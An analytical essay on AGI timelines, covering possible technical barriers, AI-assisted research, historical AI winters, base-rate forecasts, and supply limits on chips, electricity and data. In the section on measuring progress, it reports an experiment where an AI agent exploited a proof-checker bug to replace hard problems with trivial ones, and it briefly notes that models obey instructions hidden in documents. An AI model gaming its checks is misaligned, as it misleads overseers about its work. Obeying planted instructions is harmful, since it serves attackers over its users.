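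LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA system turns what it sees into a compact summary and learns to predict the summary of what it can't see, rather than the next word or every pixel of the next video frame. It can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and concentrate on where a thrown ball will land. A planner can use the same predictions to compare possible actions.

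This has had some success. In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories then used it to pick up and move new objects, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but still far from human dexterity and even further from general intelligence.

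An AGI that only does cognitive work still needs to know enough about physical things to design a bracket or plan an experiment, even if it doesn't need to load a dishwasher. If LeCun turns out to be right, developers wouldn't have to start over, because JEPA systems are also neural networks and run on the same chips. AI companies could move their engineers and data centres to them fairly quickly once the method clearly worked.

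### Forming new concepts

Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper possible limit, the "abstraction barrier", which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, proposed. Language models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, cause and gene. The models may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. Lerchner's reason is philosophical. He thinks that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to reality.

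They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual amount of text, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Hassabis has proposed an easier version, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

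A pass would be very strong evidence, but a failure would be hard to interpret. People wrote far less before 1911 than a leading model is now trained on, so a weak result might only show that the model had too little to learn from. The standard is also much higher than AGI requires. Hardly any physicist alive in 1911 could have passed. Einstein relied on geometry that mathematicians had worked out decades before, and no one has ever gone from pre-Newtonian science to relativity alone.

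This year's mathematical results are some evidence against the barrier, but weaker than they first appear, because a proof can be new without using a new concept. Genewein and colleagues suspect that AI's rapid gains on benchmarks come from mastering knowledge that people have already defined and can check. But they mainly present the barrier as an obstacle to superintelligence. They say it might hold a single AI system at about human level, which would still allow AGI.

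A weaker form of the problem could still slow progress. New concepts in physics or biology have to hold up in experiments, and an AI system can't make cells grow or chemicals react any faster. This limits scientific discovery more than it limits AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

### Have additions been enough so far?

The best argument against the stronger claim is that developers have repeatedly fixed supposedly basic weaknesses by adding something. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning helped overcome them in mathematics, as did better memory and other additions on ARC-AGI-3. In July, Jens Lehmann and two colleagues let a general-purpose model delegate part of the work to a program-builder, which wrote a working simulation of each game and tested it against what had happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists their entry at 100% on the public games,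 for under $3,000. According to The Next Web, a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

Engineers who know the test can build the missing ability into the software by hand, so a sceptic can fairly object that scores on the public games partly reflect the engineers' own intelligence. This objection is less convincing for Astra's 62.7%, because the harness was minimal and the games were not public.

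Genewein and colleagues accept that some weaknesses might come from the method itself. One arises when a model learns to act from records of what other people did. Suppose doctors prescribed the right drug because they had examined the patient, but the records leave out the examination. A model that imitates the doctors will also prescribe a drug, and may then treat its own prescription as evidence that the drug was justified, because in the records it always was. More records of the same kind won't fix this. The model has to act, see the results and learn from them, which is close to what Sutton says.

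Another candidate is the tendency of models to obey instructions hidden in a document. This may be unavoidable in a system that is very good at adapting its predictions to whatever it has just read. Both problems have become less severe with each generation of models, and reinforcement learning does let models learn from their own actions. But both could keep becoming milder for years without going away.

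### Can AI find the missing pieces?

If something is still missing, AI systems may help find it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because Anthropic had its own models rate the work. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, also credits AI models that help build their successors with the recent jump in Gemini's abilities, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

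A quarter of the work is less than it sounds. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubling therefore implies that AI also speeds up the work people still lead. The effect grows steeply as the share rises, to twofold at 50% and tenfold at 90%. Sarma and colleagues suggest 50% as the point at which anyone who assumes a long timeline should reconsider.

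But research tends to get harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep computer chips improving at their usual pace as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues expect AI research to follow the same pattern, but think artificial researchers could more than make up for it. Training 18 times as many people takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same price after about 15 months. They concede this estimate is slightly generous, because part of the growth comes from spending more. With better hardware and methods alone, it would take nearly two years.

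Bloom's figure is less alarming than it looks, even without artificial researchers. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the period, so each thousandfold gain needed nearly four times as many researchers. If AI methods improve threefold a year and each gain requires the same proportional increase in researchers as it did for chips, the number of researchers has to grow by about 24% a year. AI companies could sustain that for quite a while. However, algorithms may not follow the same pattern as chips, and researchers also need compute for their experiments.

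A more serious problem with this remedy is that the comparison with 18 times as many people assumes artificial researchers are as good as human ones. If AI lacks the ability to have original ideas or to learn from months of failed experiments, a million copies will lack it too. They could still test many human ideas quickly, and progress in AI has mostly come from small improvements that add up. So automation is a strong remedy if researchers can find the missing ingredient by trying thousands of variations, but a much weaker one if they need a new idea and don't know what it looks like.

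### Measuring progress towards general ability

Trying thousands of variations works only if there is a reliable way to tell which ones are better. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of such a method the "evaluation problem". Developers need, but do not have, a measure of general intelligence that gives quick, detailed feedback and still works once AI surpasses the people who would judge it.

Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because the best models all score near the top. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months by its most favourable measure. Published results can also change. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publication. One hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions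 in that test.

Optimising hard against a flawed test makes things worse. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A company that chose its next model by the number of accepted proofs would have favoured models that used the trick.

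This problem is worst for superintelligence. On the way to AGI, developers can still compare machines with people, let AI write new tests, or have models compete against each other. They can also use goals that are hard to fake, such as real scientific discoveries, but those give feedback slowly and rarely. Without an agreed measure, people may not agree on whether AGI has arrived. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested when Astra came out that people might look back on it as the model that was AGI, but the foundation whose test OpenAI cited disagreed.

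Slow feedback makes continual learning especially hard to develop. A developer can run thousands of ten-minute games in an afternoon, but testing whether a system gets better at a job over six months takes either six months or a convincing simulation of the job. Three years allows only six such trials in sequence, although a company can run many in parallel. This could easily delay AGI by a few years. It would cause a ten-year delay only if simulated jobs were a poor substitute for real ones and the system couldn't make up for a lack of learning by keeping well-organized notes.

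## How likely is an obstacle that nobody has foreseen?

The obstacle that delays AGI could be one that nobody has thought of, rather than continual learning or another gap that researchers have already proposed. The history of AI and other technologies gives a rough idea of how often such obstacles turn up and how long they last.

### What stopped AI before

The founders of AI expected quick results. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science around 1978. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these early forecasts to their original sources and thinks people now exaggerate how bad the forecasts were. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, but 42% thought it would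 take more than 50.

Neural networks were the first approach to stall. A perceptron, the early version, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a single layer of perceptrons can do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, a perceptron would need

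0 ≤ *t*, *a* > *t*, *b* > *t* and *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, and 2*t* is at least *t*, so the last condition can't hold. Adding a second layer solves the problem, but researchers had no established way to train several layers. Neural network research lost almost all its funding and recovered only in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust the weights in every layer.

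People still argue about whether 1960s computers could have trained such networks anyway. In the discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay by Yuxi Liu, a computer engineer says this would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Another commenter points to TD-Gammon, a small network that learned backgammon in the 1990s with about 2 × 10¹³ operations of training. Hardware of a type that existed in 1962 might have performed 10⁸ operations a second and finished that training in about two days. This estimate assumes engineers could have scaled up the hardware and added circuits for backpropagation, but it suggests that missing theory was the main obstacle for small networks. Lack of money then lengthened the delay. When Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, few people were working on networks and could have used it.

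The rest of AI at the time relied mostly on logic and search. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), written for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed the disappointments of this work on the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step of a proof, there are 10¹⁰ possible ten-step proofs and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step ones. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further, so the obstacle was theoretical and more compute hardly helped. The report caused a loss of confidence in British AI that lasted almost a decade.

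John McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many tricks for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had been too optimistic about those tricks. So researchers had foreseen the obstacle but not how long it would take to get around it. In chess, for example, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon predicted, largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. Enough compute eventually overcame this obstacle in chess, unlike in theorem proving.

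Expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, brought funding back around 1980. By 1986, one of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. But the rules gave unreliable answers just outside their intended scope, the systems couldn't learn, and the knowledge was expensive to write down and keep up to date (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). The market crashed in the late 1980s.

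The obstacle here was the method. Computers were getting cheaper, and investors were generous until customers lost faith. The Cyc project suggests that more money would not have been enough. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense as rules. By 2017 it had 24.5 million rules and was still far from general intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

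Researchers call the periods of lost funding and interest AI winters. Senator dates them to the mid-1970s until 1980 and the late 1980s until the mid-1990s. Two winters in 70 years is one every 35 years. At that rate, the chance that another starts in the next ten years is

1 − e^(−10/35) ≈ 25%,

and the chance for the next three years is 8%.

Two AI winters are very little to base a rate on, and both are debatable. Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who remembered 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" because applications kept overall funding up. Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the 1980s was about useful products, so the crash that followed set back few forecasts of AGI. If only one winter counts, the ten-year figure falls to 13%.

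### Fusion, driverless cars and the human genome

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Researchers tried to hold hot gas in place with magnetic fields, but the gas became turbulent and lost heat far faster than early theory had implied. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers had put in, but no fusion power plant supplies a grid yet. The original obstacle was scientific, though many fusion researchers also blame decades of low funding for the delay.

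Driverless cars had a shorter delay with a different cause. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of one American metropolitan area. The cars had handled ordinary traffic well for years, but rare situations held them back. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a car can drive well for thousands of test miles and still be much more dangerous than a human driver.

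The Human Genome Project, by contrast, began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished two years early, although about 8% of the sequence was too repetitive to read until 2022. Its scientists already had a method that worked and mostly needed to make it faster and cheaper. The genome project is a good comparison for AGI if larger training runs and many small improvements are enough to reach it, but fusion is a better one if AGI depends on something researchers don't yet understand.

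Picking examples like these makes it easy to reach any conclusion. A more systematic approach is to ask how long ambitious technologies usually take.

### Treating each year as a trial

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) deliberately ignores how close AI seemed to be and estimates when AGI will arrive using only how long people have been trying to build it without success. The estimate therefore already includes any obstacle, foreseen or not.

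Each year of research since 1956 counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N*, then in Davidson's preferred version the chance after *n* years of failure is

1 / (*N* + *n*).

The chance that the next *k* years all fail is (*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for complete ignorance that amounts to setting *N* at 2. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten.

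To choose a better *N*, Davidson looked at comparable efforts. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop took a median of 75 years. That figure excludes failed efforts, so it is probably too low. Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance each year of settling a given notable conjecture. Davidson considers all of this weak evidence and prefers an *N* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as a best guess.

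The table shows how much depends on that choice. The last column applies the same formula to the end of 2026.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Years needed for even odds | AGI by 2036, judged from 2020 | AGI by 2036, judged from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

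Seventy years of failure affect the estimate less than the starting assumption does. With *N* at 300, those years lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. So the many failed predictions about AI are not strong evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 5% must be relying mostly on an assumption, made before any research began, that AGI would take centuries.

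A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* objects that AI research had no clear "first trial" and that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to one. That's a fair complaint about the wording, but the probability can also be chosen by what it implies over longer periods. For example, anyone who finds even odds after 299 years too pessimistic can pick a smaller *N*.

The last column shows a more serious problem. AI made more progress from 2020 to 2026 than in any earlier six years, yet the method lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 because it counts those years as six more failures. Davidson partly corrected for this by also counting increases in compute as trials. Compute has grown so quickly that many of those trials fall in recent years, which raises the best guess for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Davidson averaged several versions of the method, allowed a 10%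 chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% overall, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

These figures are far too low as forecasts now, but they are still useful as something to fall back on. Suppose a trend-based forecast gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2036, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the forecast has missed something important. If Davidson's 8% applies in that case, the overall chance is

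0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 8% ≈ 74%.

The 20% in that calculation has to come from somewhere else. Laplace's rule can supply a number, but the number depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If each AI boom is a trial, the rule gives the current one a 75% chance of ending in a winter, because both earlier booms did: (2 + 1) / (2 + 2). This estimate has no time limit, unlike the 25% for the next ten years, and it rests on only two booms. Senator compares the present boom with the one in expert systems, but also notes that some booms end because the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did.

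### What evolution shows

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have given a reason to doubt that a very large hidden obstacle exists. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it too. But as noted earlier, anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether people can still tell if intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

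How much people can learn from their own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone wakes up in one of the first ten rooms and has to guess how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so being in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times more likely than tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, existing is also evidence for the outcome with more people. That favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the odds even.

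Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, since all observers find that it did. The self-indication assumption instead makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely, because easy evolution produces that many more observers. This would settle the question without any fossil evidence, which seems like a good reason to distrust self-indication. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that also works under self-sampling.

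The best evidence on how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from other animals. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was, but they needn't find it in others. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools and have good memories. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, and it was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. So getting from simple nerves to a fairly clever animal probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. But evolving nervous systems in the first place might have, and animal brains might work in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought.

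Timing provides more evidence. Suppose intelligence needed *n* very unlikely steps, one after another. The chance of completing them all within time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. If there were seven such steps, the share of successful planets that finished as early as Earth would be

(4.5 / 5.6)⁷ ≈ 22%.

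With thirty steps it would be about 0.1%, so there were probably not many. In this model the steps also tend to be spread evenly over the period. With seven steps, there is less than a 1% chance that two fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This makes a long series of hidden obstacles between animal and human intelligence unlikely, but the calculation still allows for one, which could be enough to delay AGI. Engineers also can't resort to simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The low end would require about ten million billion H100 chips. Smarter methods would need much less computation, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

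### Forecasters have recently expected too little

Recent AI forecasts have mostly been wrong in the opposite direction from those of the 1950s. In October 2026 Todd compared a year and a half of predictions with what happened:

| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
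| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

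Todd traces the early errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and partly to misreading test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% may be as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%, because scores tend to rise faster in the middle of their range. Todd wasn't always too cautious, since the forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 looks too high.

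"Almost everyone" looks a little too strong in light of an earlier survey. Epoch AI analysed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected AGI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached 80.9%. They were furthest off on revenue, which was nearly twice what they had predicted.

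In the same survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as people who expected it later, so their accuracy on test scores doesn't show which group is right about AGI. The two groups may agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about what the tests leave out. The tests in the survey mostly had clear goals and quick feedback, while real research involves enormous programs and many jobs at once.

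### What the tests might miss

Earlier obstacles often didn't show up in the results people were watching. In 1974, the computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth". According to Muehlhauser, Hillis saw a few years later that the impressive demonstrations didn't carry over to larger problems. Driverless cars also did well on ordinary roads long before they could cope with rare events. An AI that scores 94% on a mathematics test could have a similar weakness in work that takes months. Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, which may be a sign of such a weakness.

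But much of the recent evidence doesn't come from prepared tests. The open mathematical problems had no known solutions, customers pay for results they can check, and METR measured faster development inside a working company. An unforeseen obstacle would have to block AGI without preventing any of these results. This could happen if, for example, AI remained excellent at problems with checkable answers but poor at judgement that takes years to prove right or wrong. Fewer obstacles could do this now than in 1974, when the best programs moved blocks around on a simulated table.

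Under Bayes' rule, recent progress is evidence against a serious obstacle only if the obstacle would have made that progress less likely. Suppose someone starts with the historical 25% chance that a serious obstacle appears within ten years, and thinks the recent progress had an 80% chance of happening with no such obstacle ahead. If an obstacle would usually have slowed progress already, so that this much progress had only a 30% chance of happening with one ahead, their estimate falls from 25% to 11%. If the obstacle lies in something nobody measures, the progress was just as likely either way, and the estimate stays at 25%.

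Some obstacles of this kind would last less than a decade. Past setbacks lasted about fifteen years for neural networks and almost ten for British AI, but the winter after expert systems was probably shorter. If half of such obstacles last ten years or more, the chance of one that long starting by 2036 is roughly 5% to 13%. It would delay AGI only if it started before AGI arrived. For someone who expects AGI within three years, the same assumptions give about a 2% to 4% chance of that happening.

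## Can the supply of chips, electricity and data keep up?

Shortages are easier to foresee than hidden flaws in a method, because people can count factories, power stations and web pages. A large training run needs many AI chips, enough electricity to run them for months, and training data. In August 2024, the research institute Epoch AI asked whether suppliers could meet these needs until 2030 if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year. More than two years later, we can check some of its answers.

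### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates how many chips and how much electricity and data one developer could get by 2030, and how large a training run these would allow. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, counting a newer chip as the number of H100s it can replace.

| Constraint | Supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest possible training run |
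|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Electricity at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays in moving data | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

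The electricity requirement comes from a simple calculation. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger than the one for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, shorter numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW,

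or about 6 gigawatts (GW). The most power-hungry factories of the time, such as aluminium smelters, used about 1 GW.

Training runs have kept to this schedule as far as outsiders can tell. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times what GPT-4 used a little over two years earlier, or almost exactly fourfold growth a year. At the same pace, a developer would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. But the leading companies now disclose little about their training runs, so the largest runs of 2026 could be ahead of or behind the trend.

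### Memory is the tightest part of the chip supply

Making AI chips takes three kinds of production, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the processors, printing them on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

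Packaging was the slowest step in chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase. In 2024, Epoch AI had assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, or at most fourfold in two years.

Then memory ran short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces this partly to new chips that use more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200. Memory rose from about half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. All three manufacturers have in effect sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which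 suggests that paying a higher price is not enough to get more memory this year.

The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the price of renting an H100 rose by about 30% in the months after November 2025. This is weaker evidence of a memory shortage, because a shortage of buildings with enough power to run newer chips would also raise rents.

Wafers will probably be the next problem. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. For now, AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, which is much quicker than waiting for a new factory. TSMC's first factory in Arizona, which it began building in 2021, reached volume production only at the end of 2024.

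Outbidding other buyers stops working once AI chips use most of the wafers. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year while total production grew by 15%, which is within the range Epoch AI expected, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 100% in a little under four years. From about 2029, the number of AI chips could grow only as fast as manufacturers added factories, even if no war cut off the factories in Taiwan.

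Despite these bottlenecks, the supply of chips is growing more than fast enough for the 2030 run. That run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If no developer can get more than a fifth of the total, the world needs about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that the total had tripled within a year. If it kept tripling each year, it would pass 100 million in mid-2027.

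Growth has slowed since 2023, however. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Waiting for electricity

Epoch AI was too pessimistic about electricity. It estimated that all AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 GW in 2030, with a third of that, 10 GW, going to the best-supplied developer. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, three years ahead of Epoch AI's estimate, though it may miss that target.

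Individual data centers have also grown quickly. The largest by power capacity, which Amazon built for Anthropic, is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would reach 6,000 megawatts around the end of 2028.

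The projects now under construction suggest somewhat slower growth. Of the sites Epoch AI knew of in June 2026, none was expected to have much more computing power than Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, until October 2027. Much larger sites in Iowa and Louisiana should follow by January 2028. If they open on time, the largest site's computing power will have grown 3.4-fold in 18 months, doubling every ten months rather than every seven as before. Growth could be faster if Epoch AI has missed some projects, or slower if construction is delayed.

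The price of electricity hardly matters to AI developers. An H100 chip draws about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres typically paid in 2024, a year of electricity costs about $1,300, while the chip costs about $30,000. Even if the price of electricity doubled, it would still be a small part of the bill.

The time it takes to get power matters much more, because the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. In 2024, new American power stations waited an average of five years for a grid connection. A transmission line took about ten years, and a large transformer could take two years to arrive. But a gas or solar plant took less than two years to build, so developers have a strong reason to put power stations next to their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection.

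Bypassing the grid doesn't always work. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, but two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. The federal regulator sided with the utilities in November 2024, and Amazon later agreed to take the power through the grid. There is also a waiting list for gas turbines. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, said in December 2025 that it had sold out through 2028. Over a longer period, though, the United States can add gas power quickly. It added a net 250 GW between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year.

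Companies can run into different limits at the same time. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in October 2025 that the company might have chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Memory still looks like a tighter limit than power in late 2026. A developer that can't get power in one state can build in another state or abroad, but every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from one of the same three manufacturers.

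### Local opposition

Developers also need permission to build. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

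The number of measures is a poor guide to how much planned capacity they affect, since a measure may block a gigawatt or apply where nobody had proposed a data centre. Epoch AI tracks 86 data-centre sites that together hold about 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of roughly 0.5% each. Even the largest sites hold only a few per cent, so a refusal by one town makes little difference to the total.

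Widespread refusals would matter more, but perhaps less than people expect. Suppose local votes removed a quarter of all the AI capacity that companies had planned to have by a certain date. If capacity triples every year, the industry would reach the planned total

ln(4/3) / ln 3 ≈ 0.26 years

late, which is about three months. Losing half would cost less than eight months. To delay AGI by years, opponents would have to lower the growth rate itself, for example by persuading whole states to refuse new sites or new power lines. The November votes suggest that politicians who tried this could find support.

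### Is the text running out?

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, is the best-known projection of when developers will run out of human writing. It estimates the stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the fact that a model can usefully read the same text several times. If training sets keep growing as they have, it projects that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

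Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion, nearly three times the stock. Epoch AI thought that images, audio and video could plausibly triple the available data, which would be just about enough. But a model may learn much less about law or programming from a token of video than from a token of text.

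If developers ran out of new text, they could still train larger models on the text they have, with smaller gains each time. They can also use data that models generate, such as successful attempts during reinforcement learning at problems whose answers can be checked.

Models can produce more than enough of this material. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, depending on the length of the requests. Even the lowest rate amounts to 300 trillion tokens a week. The problem is therefore the quality of the new data and the cost of the compute needed to make them.

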